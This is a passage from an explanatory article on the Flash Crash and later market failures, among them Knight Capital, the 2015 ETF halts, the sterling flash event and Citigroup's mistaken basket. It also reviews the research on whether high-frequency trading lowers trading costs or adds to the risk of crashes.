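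As an alternative, the committee suggested "peak load" pricing. Exchanges pay rebates for waiting orders and charge fees to traders who accept those orders. Under the proposal, both would rise in turbulent markets to attract bids when they were scarce. Even a rebate of several cents would do little to offset the risk of bidding for a share that had just lost $5, and the committee conceded that some firms might leave whatever the incentive. But it hoped that higher rebates would keep more firms in the market early in a fall, before a pause became necessary. The SEC did not adopt the idea.

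The SEC also dropped the idea of a minimum order lifetime, which it had asked about in January 2010. Supporters argued that if bids had to stay in place for, say, a second, investors could rely on the prices they saw. But if prices fell before market makers were allowed to cancel their bids, faster traders could sell to them at the old prices, and market makers would quote wider spreads to make up for the losses. The committee did not recommend a minimum lifetime, though it saw instant cancellation as one reason order books could empty so fast. It suggested that the agencies consider a uniform fee for firms that cancel a high proportion of their orders, but the SEC did not impose one.

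Members of Congress introduced three bills to tax trading in the 2013–14 Congress and three more in the next, according to the Congressional Research Service, but none became law. Two of the earlier bills would have charged 0.03% of a trade's value, or 0.6 cents on a $20 share. An investor who holds for years would hardly notice that, but it is a large part of a market maker's gain of a cent or two. The tax would therefore have reduced high-frequency trading in general, including the buying that investors rely on when they sell.

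In June 2014 Mary Jo White, then chair of the SEC, announced a plan aimed at "aggressive, destabilizing trading strategies in vulnerable market conditions". It included a rule against disruptive trading during short periods when the market is fragile, but the SEC never formally proposed that rule. The plan also called for closing an exemption that let some proprietary firms avoid FINRA membership, which the SEC did not do until 2023. White also wanted to clarify when such firms must register as dealers. The SEC adopted a rule on this in February 2024, but a federal court in Texas struck it down that November.

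The CFTC made the most ambitious attempt to regulate the programs themselves. In November 2015 it proposed Regulation Automated Trading, or Regulation AT. The proposal would have required risk controls at exchanges, at the large firms that guarantee customers' trades, and for those who traded heavily for their own account. Proprietary firms that used algorithms and connected directly to an exchange would have had to register. The most controversial provision would have let the CFTC inspect a firm's source code without a subpoena. Trading firms objected that a leak could reveal their most valuable secrets, and a revised version in 2016 did not satisfy them. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2020. Later that year, it adopted three general principles, which require exchanges to have rules against disruption, apply risk controls to electronic orders, and report serious incidents.

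### Did officials come to tolerate such crashes?

This record may mean that officials tolerated the Flash Crash as a consequence of machine trading. None of them said this, so the interpretation depends on comparing their aims with the measures they adopted.

Regulators spoke firmly at first. Five days after the crash, Schapiro called the disappearance of meaningful prices "unacceptable" and said that the SEC wanted to "ensure that it does not occur again". In testimony on 20 May, she described the coming pauses more cautiously, as measures to "help protect against a recurrence". That October, Chilton said that regulators had to find ways to assure investors that "it won't happen again", but added that the market needed "at worst, a defibrillator" to restart it. In *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, issued the same day, Schapiro and Gensler (2010) spoke of "fair,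 efficient and resilient" markets.

From the start, officials wanted both to prevent another crash and to contain one if it happened. In her first testimony, Schapiro discussed pauses at length and took comfort in how quickly prices had recovered. But the proposals that survived were pauses, bands and halts, which all take effect after prices have started to fall. Proposals meant to keep buyers in the market, such as duties for HFT firms and peak-load pricing, mostly disappeared. In *Throwing the Baby Out with the Bath Water*, a 2011 trade-press column, Daly noticed the same division in the committee's recommendations, between changes to prevent a similar event and changes for the next time one happened.

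Officials took effective steps to prevent shares from trading at a penny. But they accepted that the firms supplying most of the bids might stop bidding without warning, and that share prices could then fall several percent in minutes before a rule stopped the fall. The committee wrote that even on an ordinary day, "limit order books can quickly empty and prices can crash".

The committee and Schapiro gave several reasons for keeping a market with this weakness. The committee credited the new structure with more competition and lower trading costs. Schapiro noted that markets run by people had also crashed, most severely in 1987, and that automated markets had generally worked smoothly through the financial crisis of 2008. She also said that firms that withdrew on 6 May may have acted appropriately under the rules, because trading had become too risky for them. This is a reasonable defence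 of the firms, but it gives investors no assurance that they would keep trading next time.

The opposing view is that this was ordinary learning from an accident. Investigators worked out what had failed, and regulators and exchanges fixed many of the failures one by one. When the single-stock pauses proved flawed, they designed something better. They were sceptical of market-maker duties because they knew how these had performed in earlier crashes. On this view, adding safeguards against crashes does not imply that anyone finds crashes acceptable.

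This view explains the pauses, the bands and the ban on stub quotes well. It explains the audit trail less convincingly, since regulators needed the trail to learn from the next accident and it took a decade to cover brokers' orders. It also does not explain why the SEC never ran even a small trial of peak-load pricing, which might have shown whether better incentives could keep firms trading in a falling market. The joint committee that suggested the idea has been inactive since 2014, according to the CFTC.

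## What did later failures show?

After 2010, trading firms still sent huge numbers of orders by mistake, and prices across whole markets still swung sharply and recovered within minutes. The new halts and price bands limited some of the damage, but in August 2015 they also added to it. The table lists five well-documented cases.

| Case | Trigger | Duration | Loss or price move | What stopped it | What changed |
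|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital, 1 August 2012 | Old code left on one server | 45 minutes | Over $460 million | Staff shut off the orders | Penalty, outside review, merger |
| US Treasuries, 15 October 2014 | None identified | 12 minutes | Ten-year yield fell 0.16 points and rebounded | No halt; prices reversed | Trade reporting from 2017 |
| US shares and ETFs, 24 August 2015 | Heavy selling at the open | About 10 minutes for SPY, longer for many ETFs | SPY down 7.8% at its low | Buyers returned | Common reopening rules in 2017 |
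| Sterling, 7 October 2016 | Heavy selling in a thin market | Under 10 minutes of extreme disorder | About 9% | Automatic selling eased, bids returned | Lessons added to an industry code |
| Citigroup, 2 May 2022 | Number typed in the wrong field | 14 minutes | $48 million | The trader cancelled | Tighter limits, £61.6 million in fines |

### Knight Capital

In 2012 Knight Capital, which had commissioned the paper by Angel and colleagues, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. The fullest account of its failure is the SEC's enforcement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

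Knight's router took a customer's "parent" order and sent smaller "child" orders to trading venues until it had filled the parent. The router still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg originally counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped when they filled it. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router's code and did not retest Power Peg. From then on, if anything activated Power Peg, it would keep trading even after it had filled the parent order.

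In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could use an NYSE programme for retail orders. The code was meant to replace Power Peg and reused the flag that had once switched Power Peg on, a yes-or-no marker on each order. From 27 July, staff installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers. A technician missed one server, and Knight did not require a second person to check the work. The flag now started the new code on seven servers and Power Peg on the eighth.

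If a customer wanted 500 shares, seven of the servers would buy 500 and stop, but the eighth would keep sending orders with no limit. On 1 August, 212 customer orders went through the faulty code and produced about four million trades, or roughly 19,000 per order. Knight ended up owning $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy, spread across 80 companies. In another 74 companies, it had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

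From about 8:01 that morning, a Knight system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Nobody acted on them before trading opened at 9:30.

Knight also could not stop the router automatically. The unwanted positions collected in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the software that sent orders. Senior staff saw the positions growing when the market opened, but their monitoring screen did not display the limits, fell behind when volume was heavy, and could not quickly show where the positions came from. Knight had no procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, so the router kept trading while technicians searched for the problem. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which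 let Power Peg run on those as well.

People could understand every program involved in this failure. The SEC concluded that a simple double-check of the installation or a procedure for monitoring the emails could have prevented the loss. Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its desks lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data. The firm fixed that fault without considering whether its other systems could send bad orders.

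The rules introduced after the Flash Crash had mixed results. The market access rule had been in force for a year and required the kind of checks that Knight lacked, but Knight's review had concluded that the firm complied. The rule did not prevent the failure, though the SEC could use it to punish Knight afterwards. The single-stock pauses did not apply until 9:45, so they could not stop trading in the first 15 minutes. The published thresholds for cancelling trades worked better. The NYSE cancelled trades in only six stocks, where prices had moved by at least 30%, so traders who had dealt with Knight in other stocks could rely on their trades, and Knight had to bear the rest of its loss.

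The loss pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Investors put in $400 million within days, and in July 2013 Knight merged with Getco, a high-frequency trading firm.

### Citigroup's mistaken basket

Ten years later, a trader at Citigroup in London made a far larger mistake and lost about a tenth as much. On 2 May 2022 the trader meant to sell $58 million of European shares, but typed 58 million into the field for the number of units of an index, which created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK markets, traces what happened to the order.

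The trader checked the size in a field that should have multiplied the number of units by the index's price. The price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right. A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The trader overrode all the warnings that could be overridden. Limits that traders could not override blocked $248 billion of the basket, and the trader confirmed the remaining $196 billion on another screen.

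An execution algorithm then began selling a small part of each order at a time, scheduled to match the volume-weighted average price over the rest of the day. Other controls suspended most of the orders as they traded. By the time the trader noticed the error and cancelled the orders, at 9:10 a.m., the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion, or about 0.3% of the original basket.

A major index of European shares fell to just over 4% below its previous close within five minutes of Citigroup's first sales. The FCA says only that the sales "coincided" with the fall. Citigroup was selling in 13 countries on a public holiday in London, so its sales very probably caused much of the fall.

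Several controls failed at Citigroup, but unlike at Knight, enough others worked to keep the loss small. The most important missing control was a cap on the value of a whole basket, which Citigroup's New York desk had had since 2013. Human monitoring was also poor. One team's system filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's supervisor of banks. The team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. The PRA had repeatedly criticised the firm's trading controls since 2018. Citigroup added the cap, set at $4 billion, within two weeks.

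### Treasuries and sterling

No one has found a comparable mistake behind the sudden moves in US government bonds in 2014 or in the pound in 2016. On 15 October 2014, the yield on the ten-year Treasury note fell by 0.16 percentage points and rebounded between 9:33 and 9:45 a.m. A bond's yield falls when its price rises, so prices surged and then fell back. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15*, a set of slides by Carpenter, Chaboud and other officials, dates the drop in yield to the first six minutes.

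The move began at 9:33, an hour after weak retail sales figures came out, and the figures explain little of it. *The U.S. Treasury Market on October 15, 2014* (2015), a joint report by staff of the U.S. Department of the Treasury and four other agencies, found no single cause, but it did find that firms protected themselves in different ways. Banks widened their spreads and for a time offered few or no bonds for sale on the main electronic venues. Firms trading for their own account, many of them at high speed, kept their spreads narrow but cut the size of their orders, accounting for most of the shrinkage in the order book. They also did a larger share of the trading than usual.

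As in the E-mini in 2010, the fast firms kept trading but would not take on much risk. Anyone who looked only at the bid-ask spread or total volume would have missed the problem.

Just after midnight in London on 7 October 2016, the pound fell from $1.26 to about $1.15 in 38 seconds. Several electronic platforms briefly had no bids for pounds. The main account is *The sterling 'flash event' of 7 October 2016* (2017), written by central bankers for the Bank for International Settlements.

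Much of the selling was probably automatic. Banks that had dealt in currency options needed to sell more pounds as the price fell to keep their risk constant, much as portfolio insurers had sold futures in 1987. The BIS estimates that option hedging and customers' standing orders could have required sales of up to £3.5 billion. In the ten minutes surrounding the fall, about £2 billion changed hands on the two venues it studied. The comparison suggests that the pressure to sell was large, although not all of the £3.5 billion reached the market and those two venues normally handle only a fraction of sterling trading.

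The CME paused its sterling futures for ten seconds early in sterling's fall and halted them again later. A similar pause had seemed to help the E-mini in 2010. But the E-mini traded on one exchange, so pausing it stopped the whole market, whereas currencies trade on 60 or 70 platforms. Some sterling market makers relied on the CME for prices and hedging, so the halts may have driven them out of a market that was still falling. The BIS could not separate the effect of the first pause from that of the fall itself.

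People were not a dependable backstop either. In *Market Functioning*, a Bank of England speech, Salmon (2017) noted that both human and automated traders withdrew. Some banks' overnight staff had less experience of sterling and lower risk limits. No bank important to the whole financial system suffered a material loss, and some credited lessons from January 2015, when the Swiss central bank caused a much larger jump by removing its cap on the franc.

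### How halts distorted fund prices in 2015

The strongest evidence against the post-2010 safeguards comes from Monday 24 August 2015. The SEC staff research note *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015) reports that before trading began in New York, SPY was already more than 5% below Friday's close and the E-mini had fallen to its 5% limit. SPY reached its low at 9:35 and was back above its opening price by 9:40. Many other ETFs took longer to return to reasonable prices.

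Arbitrage ties an ETF's price to the value of the shares it holds, but it is risky when some of those shares have not opened or are halted, because traders cannot sell them and do not know what they are worth. People on the NYSE floor helped to set opening prices on volatile days. By 9:35, only 38% of the S&P 500 companies listed there had opened on the exchange, according to Hedge Fund Alpha's *Equity Market Volatility*, which reprints part of the note.

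The halts then slowed the recovery. Suppose a fund's holdings are worth $50 a unit, but panicked selling has pushed its price down to $38, where trading pauses for five minutes. Suppose the exchange lets the fund reopen no more than 3% above its last price, and a further rise of 5% triggers another pause. The fund reopens at $39.14, rises to about $41.10 and pauses again. Getting back to $50 this way takes four pauses, including the first, or at least 20 minutes. Anyone who sells in the meantime gets less than buyers would willingly pay.

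The actual pattern was similar. Of that day's 1,278 halts, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, a category made up mostly of ETFs, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. That is an average of more than three halts per product. SEC staff found that narrow limits on reopening prices at NYSE Arca, the main exchange for ETFs, had held back the funds' rebound, according to Financial Advisor's *NYSE Arca Rules Partly Responsible For August ETF Rout, SEC Says*. InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24 but little consensus emerging* quotes a complaint that the five-minute pauses were too short for the underlying markets to settle.

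The halts and late openings do not fully explain the volatility. Four-fifths of exchange-traded products had no halts, and the largest fund tracking Nasdaq shares was also extremely volatile, even though every Nasdaq stock had opened on time.

Other safeguards did too little. Six of the 41 largest companies fell more than 20% below Friday's close soon after opening, yet the price bands paused trading in only one of them. The bands were twice as wide as usual in the first 15 minutes and were measured from the opening price. A share that closed at $100 on Friday and opened at $90 could fall to about $81 before reaching a 10% band.

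The market-wide halt did not trigger because it depended on the official S&P 500 index, which used Friday's prices for NYSE stocks that had not yet opened there. The index was down 5.2%, short of the 7% threshold, while SPY was down 7.8%. In 2017 the exchanges adopted common reopening rules, which widen the limits on the reopening price in steps until buy and sell orders can be matched.

### March 2020 and a fault in the bands

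The market-wide halts had their first real test in the Covid-19 pandemic. On 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, trading stopped for 15 minutes after the S&P 500 fell 7%. Unlike in a flash crash, investors had an obvious reason to sell and prices did not bounce back within minutes. On the first three of those days, the index closed lower than it was when the halt began, and it ended 16 March down 12% for the day.

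The halts were not meant to stop prices from falling, and they did not, but markets reopened in an orderly way each time. A working group of exchanges and other market firms later concluded that the halts had worked as intended and had not caused a rush to sell before the threshold. Some of its members were judging their own rules, and nobody can observe how those days would have gone without a halt.

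Price bands can also fail because of software faults. On 3 June 2024, a fault in the system that published the bands for NYSE-listed stocks let shares in Berkshire Hathaway, Warren Buffett's company, trade at about $185 when they were worth more than $600,000. The NYSE cancelled the trades.

### Crashes that last less than two seconds

Some researchers think the famous cases are a small part of the problem. In *Abrupt rise of new machine ecology beyond human response time* (2013), the physicist Neil Johnson and his colleagues searched US share prices from January 2006 to February 2011 for very fast crashes and spikes. They counted a crash when a price ticked down at least ten times in a row and lost more than 0.8% within 1.5 seconds, and a spike when the reverse happened. They found 18,520 crashes and spikes, or about 14 per trading day. The pattern changed for events shorter than about a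 second, which they took as a sign that programs were interacting too fast for people to intervene.

Most of these crashes were small. A fall of 0.8% is 16 cents on a $20 share. A single large order can cause such a fall by using up the bids at ten successive prices, without any interaction between programs. Anton Golub, John Keane and Ser-Huang Poon examined four volatile months in the same period and traced about two-thirds of such events to intermarket sweep orders, the type that Regulation NMS lets a trader send to several exchanges at once. A pension fund's broker can send these orders as easily as an HFT firm can. Johnson's team had prices but not the traders' identities, so they could not tell these explanations apart. Their data also end two years before the price bands began.

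### Rarer, smaller or less noticed?

Regulators do not publish a regular count of flash crashes, so any claim that such crashes became rarer is weak. In early 2017, the BIS thought they were spreading to more kinds of electronic markets, including some whose size had once seemed to protect them. It added that sudden gaps in prices had also occurred when people traded by voice.

The evidence is stronger that the damage became smaller, at least in US shares. Nothing on the scale of the 2010 cancellations happened in August 2015, despite the severe selling that morning. Knight and Citigroup bore most of the losses from their own mistakes. But Citigroup's loss was small partly because its trader happened to use a slow algorithm and spotted the error before the monitoring teams did. Safeguards in Treasuries and currencies were patchier, and in 2014 the main electronic venues for trading Treasuries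 themselves had no circuit breakers.

Officials investigated these events, sometimes thoroughly, but they came to describe them more calmly than Schapiro had described the Flash Crash. The BIS treated the fall in sterling as another data point in a series, and Salmon remarked that it was over in less time than it took him to buy a latte.

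## Has machine trading made markets better or worse?

The crashes and mistaken orders of 2010 to 2022 took up a few hours out of thousands of trading days. On ordinary days, machine trading has probably lowered the cost of trading shares, especially those of large companies. The evidence for this is good for trading programs in general but weaker for the fastest ones, which also impose a small cost on everyone else. It is harder to tell whether markets have become safer, because studies of ordinary trading provide little evidence about rare disasters.

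Spreads fell during the years when programs took over trading, but other changes could explain that. Stocks switched to penny prices, computers got cheaper and exchanges competed harder. Firms may also have used programs more in stocks that were already cheap to trade. Jones (2013) warns that correlation is not necessarily causation in *What do we know about high-frequency trading?*, a research review funded by Citadel, whose businesses include a large high-frequency market maker. To test whether programs narrowed spreads, researchers need an event that brought in more programs for reasons unrelated to the spread.

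### Automatic quotes at the NYSE

The NYSE provided such an event in 2003, when it introduced a system called autoquote. Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld used it in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?* (2008; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2011). Before autoquote, specialists and their clerks typed in the exchange's best bid and offer by hand and could barely keep up. If a new order improved the best price and the specialist did nothing, software updated the quote only after 30 seconds. Autoquote published every change at once. Specialists still carried out most trades themselves, but programs elsewhere could now receive the best bid and offer immediately.

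The exchange introduced autoquote in stages, which made it possible to compare stocks that had it with stocks still waiting. Six large, active stocks got it on 29 January, more than 200 others over the next two months, and the rest on 27 May. If, for example, spreads narrowed by 2 cents in the early stocks and by 1.5 cents in the waiting ones, the 1.5 cents would be due to whatever affected the whole market, such as that spring's rising share prices. Autoquote would be the likely reason for the other half cent. The exchange had set the order in late 2002, mostly by picking big stocks whose specialists liked new technology, so the order was not a response to that spring's spreads.

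The test covered 1,082 stocks from December 2002 to July 2003. The data did not show which orders came from programs, so the researchers counted electronic messages relative to the money traded. Messages rose by about 50% in the most active fifth of stocks. In the largest fifth, the distance from the best quote to the midpoint between bid and offer shrank by 0.50 basis points (hundredths of a percent), or roughly a tenth. The prices at which investors traded moved 0.17 basis points closer to the midpoint, which saves about $8 on 10,000 shares at $45.90, the average price in that group. Fewer shares were available at the best price, but the researchers calculated that even large traders probably benefited overall.

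They expected competition between programs to squeeze the firms that supplied the quotes. To check, they split the cost of a trade in two:

*distance from the midpoint when the trade happens = what the supplier keeps + how far the midpoint then moves against the supplier in five minutes*

An investor who buys at $20.02 when the midpoint is $20.01 pays 1 cent above the midpoint. If the midpoint is $20.016 five minutes later, the supplier has kept 0.4 cents and lost 0.6 cents to the price movement. After autoquote, suppliers kept more per trade, but their losses to price movements fell by more, so investors still paid less. The researchers suspected that programs were cancelling outdated quotes before better-informed traders could trade on them, and that there were not yet enough good programs for competition to remove the extra profit.

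For smaller stocks the results were inconclusive, partly because most of them switched on the last day, leaving no stocks still on typed quotes to compare them with. The study is strong evidence that replacing typed quotes with automatic ones helped investors in large companies, but weaker evidence about the HFT firms of 2010, which had a far larger share of the market and mostly competed with other machines.

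### Do fast traders make prices more accurate?

*High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan, 2014) used Nasdaq trading records for 120 stocks in 2008 and 2009 that identified the trades of 26 HFT firms. It separated lasting price changes from temporary errors, such as a dip caused by one large sale. HFT firms tended to buy before lasting rises and during temporary dips, and to sell before lasting falls and during temporary spikes. Both habits push prices towards where they will settle. The firms did this with orders that accepted other traders' quotes, while their own waiting orders tended to lose money to better-informed traders.

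CFA Institute's *High Frequency Trading and Price Discovery* (2015), a summary for investment professionals, notes that Nasdaq's labels left out HFT desks inside large banks such as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley. Themis Trading (2013), a brokerage firm that campaigns against HFT, called the data "incomplete and subjective". Leaving out the banks' desks would overturn the result only if they traded very differently from the independent firms.

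A bigger doubt is how much the extra accuracy is worth. HFT firms predicted prices only a few seconds ahead. If a share was going to rise from $20.00 to $20.10 within three seconds anyway, someone investing for a year gains almost nothing if it rises within one second instead, but whoever had left an offer to sell at $20.00 still loses ten cents a share. Brian Weller, a finance professor, has found that algorithmic trading can even make prices less informative by discouraging research. A fund that spends months studying a company earns less from the work if programs detect its purchases and raise the price before it has finished buying.

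### Forty-two stock markets

Both of those studies used American shares. For *Algorithmic trading and market quality* (2020), Boehmer, Fong and Wu collected data for 2001 to 2011 from 42 markets in 37 countries, covering about 21,500 companies in an average year. In the 22 markets that introduced co-location, in which an exchange rents out space for traders' computers next to its own, they compared the year before with the year after.

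More algorithmic trading led to narrower spreads and less predictable short-term price movements, a sign that prices were reflecting information faster. It also lowered costs for large funds. The researchers measured these costs by "execution shortfall", the gap between the price a fund paid and the day's opening price. A fund that buys at an average of $20.06 after the stock opened at $20.00 has a shortfall of 0.3%.

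Volatility rose too, and the researchers tested several harmless explanations for this. The effect remained after they allowed for pricing efficiency and company announcements, which suggests that prices weren't moving more just because they responded faster to news. On days when algorithmic trading went with higher volatility, it also went with wider spreads, so volatile days didn't seem to be simply attracting programs that supplied more quotes. In small companies, liquidity improved less, volatility mostly rose more, and funds saved no measurable amount.

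Co-location is a less convincing natural experiment than autoquote because it reached every stock on an exchange at once, in years that included the financial crisis. Most of the results held up in a second test that used markets without co-location as a comparison, though with less statistical power. The shortfall measure also treats each day's trading as a new order. If a fund takes a week to buy and pushes the price up on Monday, that increase is already in Tuesday's opening price, so it isn't counted in the cost of Tuesday's purchases.

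### Picking off a stale quote

Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, argue that exchanges add a cost by handling orders one at a time, in order of arrival. They compared the E-mini with SPY, the fund that tracks the same index, from 2005 to 2011. The two prices moved together almost perfectly over a minute or an hour but hardly at all over a millisecond, according to the Richmond Fed's *Research Spotlight*, so for a moment after one price changes, the other is out of date.

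Suppose a market maker is offering 1,000 units of SPY at $100.01 when the E-mini jumps, making each unit worth $100.10. Five rival firms send orders to buy at $100.01, and the market maker sends a message to cancel its offer. All six saw the same price at the same instant and have equally fast equipment. The exchange must still process one message first, so each firm has a one-in-six chance. The market maker loses $90 five times out of six, or $75 on average. If it trades 10,000 units with ordinary investors between one jump and the next, it has to charge them an extra 0.75 cents a unit to break even.

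A rival that installs a slightly faster link wins every time and makes $90 per jump, up from an average of $15. The others then have to buy the same link, which returns each firm to a one-in-six chance, and all six have paid for equipment that does nothing for investors. The economists consider the race wasteful even though each firm is acting sensibly, and they propose replacing continuous trading with auctions held every fraction of a second. They valued the E-mini and SPY trade alone at about $75 million a year. In conference slides, Budish (2016) says competition on speed had not removed these profits, which looked like a "constant".

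### Counting races in London

Ordinary market data cannot show how common these races are. A firm that arrives too late to buy or cancel leaves the order book unchanged, so the data record only the winner. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, solved this problem with records that Britain's financial regulator obtained from the London Stock Exchange. The records contain 2.2 billion messages about the 350 largest listed companies, including the failed attempts, over 43 trading days from August to October 2015.

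The researchers counted a race when at least two participants went for the same shares at the same price, and one succeeded and one failed. The messages also had to arrive too close together for the second sender to have been reacting to the first, and never more than half a millisecond apart.

| Races in London shares, autumn 2015 | Result |
|---|---:|
| Races per day in an average FTSE 100 share | 537 |
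| Most common winning margin | 5 to 10 millionths of a second |
| Proportion of FTSE 100 trading volume | 22% |
| Average value of winning | About £2 |
| Races won by the six most successful firms | 82% |
| Cost to trading outside races | 0.53 basis points |

The races in an average FTSE 100 share took up a total of 0.043 seconds of the day. They were so close that in about 4% of them, small random delays inside the exchange's computers let a message that arrived later win. Firms trying to take a quote won about 90% of races, and firms trying to cancel one won 10%. The six leading firms did 80% of the taking but had posted only 42% of the quotes that were taken, so on balance they were trading against slower participants.

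A cost of 0.53 basis points is about 50p on a £10,000 trade, or about £530,000 a year for a fund that trades £10 billion annually. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut the cost of trading by 17% if market makers passed on all their savings. They put the amount at stake at about £60 million a year in Britain and $5 billion in share markets worldwide.

The worldwide figure is a rough estimate. It extrapolates from nine weeks of data on one exchange to all the others, and it ranges from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion depending on how close together messages must be to count as a race. With a window of up to three milliseconds, races made up 44% of FTSE 100 volume instead of 22%. The British measurements are more reliable, though they are now eleven years old.

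This is consistent with the NYSE study, in which programs reduced the losses from outdated quotes, because the two studies used different baselines. Hendershott and colleagues compared programs with clerks, whose quotes could be half a minute old, while Aquilina and colleagues compared an electronic market with a better-designed electronic market. Programs can be a large improvement on clerks and still cost investors more than they need to.

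Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s. HFT probably did not reach half of US trading until 2007 or 2008. Investors therefore got most of the savings from electronic trading before the speed race reached millionths of a second, and there is little reason to think they needed the race to get them.

### Calm days and bad ones

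In 2018 Congress told the SEC's staff to report on the benefits and risks of algorithmic trading. The SEC's *Staff Report on Algorithmic Trading in U.S. Capital Markets* (2020) concludes that algorithmic trading has improved many measures of market quality in normal conditions, more clearly for shares than for bonds. It adds that some types may worsen periods of unusual stress or volatility. The commissioners expressed no view on the report.

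The research supports the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Brogaard and colleagues found that HFT firms pushed prices in the right direction even on the most volatile days in their sample. But a firm's behavior over a volatile day is weak evidence of how it behaves in the worst ten minutes of a crash, because a firm that stops trading for those minutes can still look helpful over the whole day.

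Studies of difficult periods are less reassuring. Amber Anand and Kumar Venkataraman found that HFT firms on the Toronto exchange tended to stop quoting together when conditions became difficult. A market with 20 firms quoting is much less safe than it looks if all 20 leave for the same reason. Kirilenko and colleagues showed that in the E-mini on 6 May 2010, the fast firms kept trading but would not hold enough contracts to stop the fall.

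Chaboud, Vega and colleagues, in *Rise of the Machines*, found signs of similar behaviour in currencies. If programs do half the buying and half the selling and are matched at random, they will be on both sides of a quarter of all trades. Programs actually traded with each other less often than chance would predict, which suggests that they often wanted to buy or sell at the same time. The researchers saw no sign that this harmed the market, and found that programs had reduced the gaps between related exchange rates. However, their study came before the pound's crash in 2016, when similar automatic selling probably caused much of the fall.

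The speed race may add to the danger. In a letter to the CFTC, Budish, Cramton and Shim suggested that it rewards firms for sacrificing some of their code's reliability for speed. This is plausible, since every check takes time, but they were arguing for a reform they had proposed. Knight Capital's loss in 2012 came from a badly installed update, which extra time per order would not have fixed.

Regulators also have trouble seeing stress that crosses from one market to another. According to *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, a trade press article in The DESK, the CME's owner ran major venues for both Treasury futures and Treasury bonds in 2020, but no regulator had the same view of both markets.

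### Who gained and who lost?

Small investors have probably gained the most relative to what they pay. Their orders usually fit within the shares available at the best price, so they benefit directly from a narrower spread and are hardly affected by thinner order books. In 2012 Canada's regulator began charging for each message, which made HFT more expensive. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that HFT then declined and trading conditions for small investors got worse. The exceptions to these gains are small investors whose stop orders sold at the bottom of a crash, who could lose more than narrower spreads would ever save them.

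The evidence for large funds is mixed but leans towards a gain. Boehmer and colleagues found lower costs on average, at least in large and medium-sized companies. But a big order takes time to fill, and fast traders can notice it. Hirschey (2013), in *Do High-Frequency Traders Anticipate Buying and Selling Pressure?*, found that when HFT firms on Nasdaq bought by taking offers, other investors' buying tended to follow. The pattern was stronger when those investors were probably impatient, such as near the opening of trading. HFT firms might be detecting the funds' orders, or both might be responding to the same news, with the HFT firms reacting faster. In the first case, the fund pays more because its own order revealed that it was buying.

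Floor traders and dealers lost their business. Much of what investors saved had been income for brokers, specialists and dealers, so part of the fall in spreads just moved money from them to their customers without making society richer. The rest came from doing the same work with fewer people. None of these studies subtracts the lost livelihoods from investors' savings.

HFT firms took over a smaller stream of income and divided it among fewer firms. Research on Swedish shares by Matthew Baron and colleagues found that faster HFT firms earned significantly more than slower ones. Firms spend much of the estimated $5 billion a year at stake in races on microwave links, data feeds, programmers, and space in exchanges' buildings, so exchanges and equipment suppliers profit too.

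### Average savings and rare losses

Adding up these gains cannot show whether machine trading was worth the risk of a much larger crash. To use invented figures, suppose it saves investors $1 billion a year but creates a small chance of a crash that costs them $20 billion.

| Yearly chance of the crash | Average yearly loss | Average yearly result | Chance of ten years without one |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
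| 2% | $0.4 billion | $0.6 billion gain | 82% |
| 5% | $1 billion | Break even | 60% |
| 10% | $2 billion | $1 billion loss | 35% |

In the last row, machine trading costs more than it saves, but a decade of data would still have about a one-in-three chance of containing no crash and showing only the savings. The autoquote study covered eight months and the London study nine weeks. They can measure a spread to a fraction of a basis point, but they are too short to distinguish a yearly crash risk of 2% from one of 10%. More stocks or more messages would not help much, because a market-wide crash hits all the stocks together and counts as one event.

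The recorded losses are much smaller than $20 billion. Sellers lost at most about $210 million on the bad Flash Crash trades that exchanges let stand, and the buyers gained what the sellers lost. Knight bore most of its own loss. Judging by these events alone, the everyday savings very probably outweigh the damage. The case against machine trading depends on a worse event, such as a crash late in the day that does not reverse before the close, or one that bankrupts a firm that many others owe money to.

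No one can rule out that machine trading makes large crashes more likely, but the crash of October 1987 happened when people still did most of the trading, and prices did not recover within minutes. One crash of that size is not enough to estimate how often another would happen, whether people or machines do most of the trading.

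## Could the market be handed back to people?

People can switch off a trading program, cut off a trading firm or close the whole stock market, and have done all three, but nobody could run today's market by hand.

| Power | Who holds it | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Stop one program | The firm that runs it, and often its broker or the exchange | Seconds, if somebody has prepared for it |
| Stop one firm | Its broker, an exchange or a clearing house; a regulator, through its licence | Seconds to disconnect it, much longer to revoke a licence |
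| Pause the whole market | Automatic rules, the exchanges acting together, the SEC | From an instant to a few hours |
| Run the market without machines | Nobody | Years of rebuilding |

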